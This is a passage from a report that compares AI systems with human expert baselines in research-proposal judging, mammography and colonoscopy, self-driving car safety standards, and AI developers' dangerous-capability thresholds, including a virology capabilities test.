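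With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval around Fable 5's score runs from about 50% to 70%. The model therefore did worse than the researchers, and its score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Noise in the researchers' preferences doesn't explain the gap. If two researchers agree 77% of the time because each independently picks the better proposal with probability r, then r² + (1 − r)² = 0.77, so r is about 0.87. Solving the answer-key formula for the AI's accuracy gives

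a = (score − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1) = (0.60 − 0.13) / 0.74 = 64%

Even after this correction, Fable 5 is more than 20 points behind.

The filtering probably made the researchers look more consistent than they would be on ordinary proposals, just as the selection of questions raised the score of GPQA's specialists. But pairs with a clear winner should also have been easier for the AI. The researchers may share fashionable but mistaken preferences, in which case a model that judged proposals more accurately might score poorly. To test that, someone would have to carry out the proposals and see which produced useful results.

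TASTE and the peer review study are compatible because they test different skills. A reviewer can check most criticisms against the draft, whereas choosing a proposal means predicting what experts will value before there are any results. METR's researchers also found AI systems less impressive at designing new evaluations than at tasks a program can mark. A researcher could sensibly ask a model like Fable 5 to criticise two proposals but shouldn't let it choose between them. The TASTE results also make GPT-5.5's verdicts on the reviews less convincing on their own, so the editors' 26 choices out of 30 matter more, despite the small sample.

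## Cancer screening: one reader, two readers, and readers who have used AI

Radiologists look for early breast cancer on mammograms, or X-rays of the breast. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Most European countries use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If they disagree, a third radiologist or a joint discussion settles the question, a step called *arbitration*. So "as good as current practice" means different things in different countries.

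Double reading finds more cancers than single reading, as *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* notes, but it needs arbitration when the readers disagree. Suppose 8 of 1,000 women have cancer, and each radiologist flags 6 of the 8 and about 50 (5%) of the healthy women. If two radiologists make independent errors, at least one of them flags 7.5 of the cancers on average, but also about 97 healthy women. They disagree about 3 women with cancer and 94 without, and arbitration has to separate the two groups. Real radiologists' errors overlap, so a second reader adds less.

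Screening has a firmer reference standard than health advice or research reviews. A biopsy can confirm cancer in a woman who is called back, and a missed cancer often causes symptoms later. A cancer found between a negative screening and the next one is called an *interval cancer*. The standard isn't perfect, because a woman whose slow-growing cancer goes unnoticed during follow-up is counted as cancer-free. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening finds, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears.

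### One AI, two countries

McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on past mammograms from the US and the UK and compared its decisions with the radiologists' original ones. In the American data, the AI's rate of false positives (healthy women flagged) was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and its rate of false negatives (cancers missed) was 9.4 points lower. In the British data, the rates were only 1.2 and 2.7 points lower.

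The British figures compare the AI with the first of the two readers, not with the pair, so double reading doesn't explain the smaller British gap. Experience may be part of the explanation. The British screening programme expects its readers to interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while US rules require 960 over two years. The patients also differed, because British women are screened every three years and American women usually every one or two. The study can't separate the effect of better readers from that of different patients.

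The AI was about as good as the British programme's final decision, which came after double reading and any arbitration, but not clearly better. An American clinic could therefore have read the study as evidence that the AI would find more cancers, while for a British clinic the main benefit was less work. In a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, the second reader's workload fell by 88% and accuracy stayed about the same.

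### The Swedish trial

McKinney and colleagues used old mammograms, so no woman's care depended on the AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported on a trial that used AI in women's care. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas.

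About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer. In interim results on the first 80,033 women, the measured reduction in reading workload was 44.3%.

Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group with double reading, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group therefore did better than double reading, the stronger of the two usual human baselines, with little more than half the reading.

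The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had decided in advance that up to 20% more interval cancers would count as "non-inferior", and the result only just met that test.

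A trial of this size was unlikely to show a clear reduction in interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. Even if the AI had prevented a quarter of all interval cancers, reducing the count from 93 to 70, the difference would have narrowly missed statistical significance.

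The sensitivity figures are hard to interpret because the AI group had 65 more cancers in total, although random assignment should have given the two groups roughly equal numbers. Together with the interval cancers, the sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

Apart from chance, there are two explanations. Double reading may have missed about 65 cancers that hadn't yet caused symptoms, in which case its true sensitivity was about 62% (262 of 420) and the AI group's lead was 18 points. Or the AI group may have found 65 growths that would never have done harm. Without those, its sensitivity was about 77% and its lead was 3 points. The truth is probably between the two. The AI group's sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for *in-situ* ones, which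 haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless, so harmless growths are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### Comparing two ways of working

The trial avoids several problems with comparing an AI to individual experts. Women in the control group got Sweden's normal screening, including the second reader and arbitration, so nobody had to choose representative radiologists or decide what help to allow them. In Microsoft's diagnosis study, by contrast, doctors first had to work without their references and were then allowed to use them. The radiologists in the trial also worked on ordinary patients, of whom fewer than 1 in 100 had cancer. Laboratory tests of readers usually include a far higher proportion of cancers, and the readers know that no patient will suffer if they make a mistake.

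A trial like this also measures how radiologists respond to the AI. If they had ignored its good suggestions or trusted its bad ones, the results would have been worse, however accurate the software was. A hospital considering the same arrangement needs to know how well the radiologists and the AI perform together.

For the same reason, the trial doesn't show how good the AI is by itself. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the 80.5% measures how the software and the radiologists performed together. It also isn't clear how much of the gain came from helping radiologists detect suspicious areas and how much from choosing which women needed a second reader. In American clinics, one radiologist already reads each mammogram alone, so there is no second reader to remove and no workload to save that way.

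Another Swedish study, by Karin Dembrower and colleagues, came closer to testing the AI alone. The review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus an AI found 261 cancers in this study, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The AI found 246 when it was the only first reader, which was statistically no worse than two radiologists. But radiologists still discussed the flagged mammograms before anyone called a woman back, so people still controlled the false alarms.

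Routine screening in Germany and Denmark also found more cancers with AI, without more false alarms. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. In Denmark, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the programme introduced AI, and there were fewer false positives and a third less reading for radiologists. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the patients may have contributed to these results.

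### Endoscopists before and after AI

A study from Poland suggests that using AI may change how well doctors work without it, which would mean that unaided doctors are not the fixed standard used in the comparisons so far. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

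Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen. It was on some days and off on others, so the same endoscopists still did some examinations without it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

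In the three months before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to the AI's prompts become less focused and less motivated without them. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on, and another in which mammogram readers found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

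The study's main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking.

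The mix of patients changed too. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, and younger patients have far fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result, although the age adjustment only separated people under 60 from the rest. The adjustment also couldn't account for anything the centres hadn't recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

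There are two further reasons for caution. The centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest drops, as would be expected if their earlier rates had been high by chance. And the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was the same in both periods. If the endoscopists did lose some skill, they apparently missed mostly the less dangerous growths. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors described it as "hypothesis-generating".

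### Later studies of unaided skill

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 millimetres across.

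| Endoscopists and measure | Before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group had a statistically significant change between the first and last phases. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is still possible.

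Both studies may be right. The Norwegians had stopped using AI by the time of the last measurement, whereas the Poles were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also ignored growths smaller than 5 millimetres, and many of the less dangerous adenomas that the Polish endoscopists seem to have missed could have been that small.

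A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that installed AI in half its examination rooms, so its endoscopists worked both with and without it for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. However, the doctors may have improved through practice over that time, which could have hidden any loss of skill from using AI.

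The evidence for lost skill is therefore thin. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that AI-driven deskilling is starting to happen in medicine and other fields, and that 77% of physicians in a US survey worried about it. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. The Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, permanent loss among experienced endoscopists unlikely, but they provide little evidence about doctors who train with AI from the start.

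### Which unaided doctor?

Even a temporary loss would matter to anyone measuring the value of AI. At the Polish centres, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That is about 3 points higher than in unaided examinations in the same months (22.4%), but about 3 points lower than in the months before AI arrived (28.4%). Neither difference is statistically significant, but the example shows how a baseline measured after AI arrives can make AI look more useful than it is. If AI caused the drop in unaided detection, this comparison would credit it for making up part of that loss.

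In earlier randomised trials, AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues argue that if the same doctors worked in both arms of those trials, they may have performed below their usual standard in the control arm.

One way to avoid the problem is to use control clinics that don't have the AI. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in hospitals for US military veterans. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that 42 randomly chosen facilities received AI devices and 97 others served as controls, with more than 334,000 colonoscopies in all. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, so the AI was associated with a gain of about 4.9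 points relative to the controls.

A weakened control group can't explain that gain, because the control facilities hadn't received the devices. The gain is smaller than the 8.1 points from the earlier trials, which fits Budzyń and colleagues' argument. But it could also be smaller because endoscopists sometimes left the device off, or because doctors use AI more carefully in trials than in routine practice.

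The same question applies to mammography. If the radiologists in the Swedish trial read for both groups, working with AI could have made their unaided reading worse, and 73.8% would understate what double reading used to achieve. The Danish figures offer some reassurance because they compare screening with AI to screening before AI was introduced, and they still favour AI. However, other improvements over the same period could explain some of that difference.

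A baseline measured before AI arrives goes out of date. After ten years of AI in a clinic, many of its doctors may never have worked without it, and the old detection rate would come from doctors who have since retired. Calafiore quotes an editorial warning that AI could be a crutch for trainees, hiding gaps in their skill until someone takes it away. Measuring a new unaided baseline may also be hard if doctors become as reluctant to work without AI as METR's software developers were.

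For a hospital considering AI for the first time, the relevant comparison is how doctors without it perform, ideally at similar hospitals over the same months. A hospital preparing for a software failure needs to know how its own doctors would manage on the day the AI stops working. The Polish figure of 22.4% is a better guide to that than the Norwegian results, because the Norwegian doctors had time to readjust. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. They consider some loss of unaided skill dangerous when nobody keeps up the skills needed to notice that the AI is wrong, but not harmful in itself, since doctors may be turning their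 attention to parts of the examination that the AI doesn't cover.

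## Self-driving cars: the careful and competent driver as a legal standard

In most of the earlier cases, researchers chose which people to compare with an AI, but Parliament made that choice for self-driving cars in Great Britain. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim both to achieve safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles.

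The phrase comes from the law on driving offences. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, people are guilty of careless driving if their driving "falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". The offence becomes dangerous driving if their driving falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The standard describes how people ought to drive, so it is no defence that other motorists drive the same way. Someone who tailgates can be guilty even if half the cars on the road are tailgating.

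Parliament could have chosen a different standard. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department for Transport, lists three that the Law Commissions, Britain's law reform bodies, considered. A self-driving car would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. People who responded to the Commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they did not agree on how much safer.

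### The draft principles

The department published a draft Statement of Safety Principles with the consultation paper on 17 June 2026. The draft sets the minimum level of safety as "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, not higher. Its ten principles mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and driving predictably. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the statement was still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles in late November.

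The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Few self-driving cars will be on British roads at first, so it would take years to gather enough data. Crash rates also vary between types of road. Some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable.

The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Researchers could recruit such people and measure how they drive, which would turn the legal norm into a human baseline.

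### Why the careful driver is not the average driver

Crash statistics include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose these drivers cover 10% of all miles and crash six times per million miles, while careful drivers crash once. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 crashes per million miles. A self-driving car with 1.2 crashes per million miles would crash 20% less often than the average driver but 20% more often than a careful one.

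Under the draft principles, a company that compares its vehicle with human drivers should therefore use data that represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and following the rules. Such data are hard to find because police record crashes by all kinds of drivers and nobody records how many miles the careful ones drive. Engineers have built computer models of a careful driver instead.

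### The driver model in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which can take over driving on motorways. The regulation requires these systems to handle risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes the two driver models that the regulation offers as guidance on which crashes a person could have prevented.

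In the first model, another car counts as starting to cut in once it moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding at their current speeds. Deceleration rises over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is emergency braking.

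Suppose this driver is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a car going at a steady 20 metres per second (72 km/h) in the next lane starts to cut in. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second until the driver brakes.

| Stage | How much the gap shrinks |
|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk and starting to brake (1.15 s) | 11.5 m |
| Braking builds up (0.6 s), closing speed falls to 7.7 m/s | 5.5 m |
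| Full braking until the speeds match: 7.7² / (2 × 7.6) | 3.9 m |
| Total | about 21 m |

The modelled driver avoids a crash if the gap is more than 21 metres when the other car starts to cut in. With a gap of 18 metres, the driver would hit the other car at a relative speed of about 24 km/h. A regulator following the model would class that crash as unpreventable and wouldn't hold it against a self-driving system. If the other car were travelling at only 36 km/h, the driver would need a gap of 55 metres to avoid a crash.

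To find out whether real drivers do better than the model, Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded the driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers. In each case, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The team reconstructed each event and replaced the volunteer's braking with the model's response.

The model never braked in four of the 38 events, none of which ended in a crash. In 27 of the other 34, it braked later than the volunteer had, and the median delay across the 34 was half a second. The model crashed in three events. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash, so the model failed to prevent an eighth of the crashes that the volunteers had avoided. In all three of the model's crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly. An attentive person would probably react faster to a swerve than to a slow drift,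 but the model always takes 1.15 seconds to react.

Selecting only near-crashes guaranteed that every human driver in the sample had avoided a crash, but this hardly biases the result, because only three of the 685 cut-ins in the original selection were crashes. The volunteers weren't exceptional drivers, and two thirds of them were under 35. In the worked example, braking half a second earlier would reduce the gap needed to avoid a crash from 21 metres to 16. At gaps between 16 and 21 metres, a self-driving car would be excused under the model for a crash that a fairly ordinary, attentive driver could have avoided.

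The regulation's second model predicts the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the risk. It avoided every crash, but in five events it braked more than two seconds before the volunteer did, and once it reacted to a car two lanes away. A regulator using this model might expect a self-driving car to prevent crashes that no person could have foreseen. Both models are supposed to represent the same competent and careful driver, but whether a crash counts as preventable can depend on which one the regulator uses.

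### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, built a more sophisticated model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is always watching the danger. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues object to fixed reaction times because people respond at different speeds in different situations.

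In NIEON, the reaction time starts when another road user first does something surprising. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that the modelled driver accumulates evidence that a response is necessary. A car that runs a red light provides strong evidence at once, but the evidence builds slowly when a car creeps out of a side street. Waymo's researchers fitted the timing to real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was looking at the road, and added a model of how people brake and steer.

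Scanlon and colleagues tested NIEON and Waymo's system on simulations of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 of the simulations, another road user did something unexpected and Waymo's car had to take urgent action. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. By preventing crashes or making them less severe, Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

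The difference of two crashes is too small to show that Waymo's system is better at avoiding collisions. Waymo also built both the system and the driver model it was compared with, though it did publish the work. The system tested dates from 2022 or earlier. More strikingly, an attentive driver with human reactions would have prevented most of these fatal crashes. Police had reported that many of the people involved were impaired.

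NIEON is in some ways better than any real driver. It never looks away from the road, which everyone does sometimes. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) also simulate the model braking in a straight line, swerving left and swerving right, then keep the best outcome, whereas a real driver has to pick one without knowing how it will turn out.

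But the test covers only the response to an emergency, which is one part of careful driving. NIEON starts each simulation at the same speed and position as Waymo's car, whereas a careful person might have slowed down earlier and avoided the emergency. If a self-driving car habitually drove too close to the car in front, NIEON would start too close as well, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the bad habit.

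### Waymo's crash rates

Crash rates include the effects of such habits because they count every crash over millions of miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) has the latest peer-reviewed figures from Waymo's researchers and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars were involved in 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The Department for Transport cites an 85% reduction in crashes with serious injuries.

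Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about three, compared with 58 expected). Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

Comparing the raw crash reports could easily lead to the opposite conclusion. US rules long required Waymo to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, but people leave many crashes unreported, including about 32% of those that cause injuries. Waymo's researchers account for the unreported injury crashes by dividing the reported human rate by 0.68.

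The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made the opposite correction in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS went through the reports of several self-driving companies and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. If the same 22% applied to Waymo alone, its cars had about 290 crashes in the reports, and counting them all would have put Waymo's rate roughly 45% above the human rate.

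The two corrections produce almost the same result for injuries. Waymo's cars were in 81% fewer injury crashes by IIHS's count and 82% fewer by Waymo's.

Waymo has driven mainly on city streets, so its researchers leave motorways out of the human benchmark. Motorways usually have fewer crashes per mile, and including them would make human drivers look safer than they are on city streets.

The human benchmark varies widely by city, from 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco to 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are similar in the two cities, at 0.67 and 0.56. These are 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix, and the two percentages differ mostly because the benchmarks do. Compared with the Phoenix benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco rate would be 66% lower.

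Human drivers also crash more in busy districts and late at night, and Waymo does a larger share of its driving in those places and at those hours than they do. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues estimate in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that people who drove at the same places and times as Waymo would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall human crash rate. Finally, human drivers may crash more partly because many of their cars are old. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles addressed this by comparing Waymo with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years as well as with all cars.

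| Adjustment to the human benchmark | Waymo's lead without it | Waymo's lead with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add unreported injury crashes | 74% | 82% |
| Match Waymo's places and times (injury crashes) | 69% to 75% | 82% |
| Use only newer cars (property damage claims) | 88% | 86% |
| Use only newer cars (injury claims) | 92% | 90% |

None of these choices comes close to removing the lead on injuries, but the evidence on minor crashes is weaker. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

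Matching the time of day makes the comparison with the average driver fairer, but it also makes the benchmark less like a careful driver. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., presumably in part because more drivers are drunk or tired. The adjusted benchmark gives those hours more weight, so part of Waymo's measured advantage comes from outperforming people who were unfit to drive.

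### What crash rates can show about careful drivers

Waymo acknowledges that it has no crash-rate benchmark for a driver like NIEON, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that every crash involves two cars and only one driver is at fault. The average driver is then at fault in half of their crashes, so a driver who was never at fault would crash half as often as the average.

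Waymo's cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, counting crashes that other people caused. They therefore probably have fewer than a driver who never causes one, which was the second of the Law Commissions' options. The comparison with a careful and competent driver is less certain, because that driver would also avoid some crashes that other people start. But the driver would have to avoid more than half of those crashes to match Waymo.

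This doesn't settle how Waymo would do in Britain. Its figures come from mapped American cities with little snow, and the US has a higher crash rate than Europe overall, so the average American driver is probably an easier baseline to beat than the average British one. The results are also weak evidence about other companies' cars. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies don't publish how many driverless miles they cover.

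### Is it enough to beat the average driver?

Those who would accept the average driver as the standard point to the harm that waiting would cause. Suppose drivers in a region cause 1,000 serious injuries a year, and self-driving cars that are 20% safer take over a tenth of the driving. The cars would prevent about 20 serious injuries a year, so a five-year delay to improve them would mean about 100 more people seriously injured. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

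This argument assumes that the self-driving car replaces an average driver. A robotaxi may replace a professional driver, who is probably sober and may be more careful than average, or a customer who would otherwise have driven home drunk. Waymo says no suitable public data exist for comparing its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. The argument also assumes that early crashes won't turn the public against the technology and delay better versions.

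Supporters of a higher standard think that society shouldn't tolerate bad driving from machines just because it tolerates it from people. Streetsblog NYC considers human driving far too low a standard. When an earlier British government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet the proposed one. In later workshops, members of the public were more willing to accept the standard once they understood that it was higher than that of an average driver.

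The department decided against a standard higher than "careful and competent" because nobody had defined one that it could measure, and because it feared that extra requirements would delay the safety benefits. However, its own call for evidence didn't produce a clear definition of "careful and competent" either, which weakens the first reason.

A third group would judge a self-driving car partly by the kinds of mistakes it makes. On this view, a company shouldn't be able to use the crashes its cars prevent elsewhere to offset an accident that any careful person would have avoided.

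### Two cars and one pickup truck

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo explained in its recall announcement the following February that its software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move.

A careful human driver would almost certainly have kept clear of the pickup, even if they had never seen one towed that way. Waymo's cars therefore fell short of the careful and competent driver standard in this case, although their overall record was much better than that of human drivers.

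The second collision also shows that cars running the same software can all make the same mistake in an unusual situation, whereas one person's misjudgement usually affects one car. Waymo could, however, correct the mistake in every car with a software update, which nobody can do for human drivers.

The two kinds of judgement can conflict. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over a given distance and a self-driving fleet has 20, five of which a careful driver could have avoided. Withdrawing the fleet would lead to 80 more injury crashes over the same distance. But the people hurt in the five avoidable crashes can still reasonably say that the car should have done better, just as a driver with a clean record can be convicted of careless driving after a single mistake.

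A system can also pass when each crash is judged separately but fail overall. If it often got into emergencies that a better driver would have avoided, each crash might look unpreventable from the moment the emergency began, but the total number of crashes would be high. Kusano and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches. They require Waymo's system to do at least as well as NIEON across groups of similar scenarios, such as conflicts with cyclists, so that good results elsewhere can't hide a weakness in one group. They don't require it to outperform NIEON in every scenario because they consider that impractical.

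The draft British principles combine them in another way. A vehicle would have to show careful and competent behaviour before the transport secretary authorised it, and the government would then monitor whether self-driving vehicles were making the roads safer. One principle adds that these vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. The department also suggests using the same principles to judge individual collisions and decide on penalties. An accident like the one in Phoenix could then lead to a penalty or a compulsory software fix, while a fleet that prevents many more injuries could stay on the road.

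## Dangerous capabilities: expert baselines in decisions about safeguards

Under the draft British principles, a self-driving car that drives as well as a careful person may go on the road. By contrast, AI developers' safety frameworks, their company policies for managing the most severe risks, call for stronger safeguards when a model can stand in for a certain kind of expert or give novices an expert's abilities. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model.

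### Which people the frameworks refer to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, uses a different human reference point for each of three dangers.

| Danger | Human reference point | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Novices, such as people with an undergraduate science degree | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" |
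| New chemical or biological weapons | World-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
| Automated research | Anthropic's own research staff | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" |

Anthropic would also consider the research threshold met if AI progress doubled in speed and the automation of research plausibly explained much of the increase.

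Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has since changed two of these thresholds. The February threshold for new weapons covered models that could significantly help, for example, a team with experts and moderate resources to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised this threshold in May, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). To meet it, a model now has to be able to replace a scarce specialist, which is harder than helping a team, but the weapon only has to be about as harmful as COVID-19.

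The research threshold has changed more. In 2025, one of its two levels was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The February version instead used a model's ability to make two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

Crossing a threshold also has less definite consequences than before. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to have specified safeguards, or interim measures, in place before releasing a model that had crossed one. The current policy commits Anthropic to keeping its existing protections against novices who want to make weapons, but it presents the most ambitious measures as industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

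A human reference point also needs a date, because people's tools improve. Anthropic suggests comparing a team that uses the new model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compared novices who use a model with people who have the tools of 2021. Without a fixed date, a large increase in danger could go unnoticed. If three successive models each made novices 1.5 times as successful as the previous one did, together they would multiply novices' success by almost 3.4, even though no single model doubled it.

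### Virologists tested in their own specialties

The research organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions are about how to solve practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Epoch AI lists it among the three public tests that AI companies use most often in their biological evaluations.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and 322 remained after review, editing and trials with non-experts. For the human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions matched to their declared specialties, so a low score can't be explained simply by virologists working outside their fields.

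The virologists, who could use the internet, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

Newer models are hard to compare with these virologists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, uses a version of the test with 279 questions but leaves out the 172 of them that need images. The virologists' 22.1% isn't a baseline for the remaining 107, which people might find easier or harder than the full set. The report also covers a newer test on human pathogens, on which a score of 31% is above the median for biologists who answered questions in their own fields.

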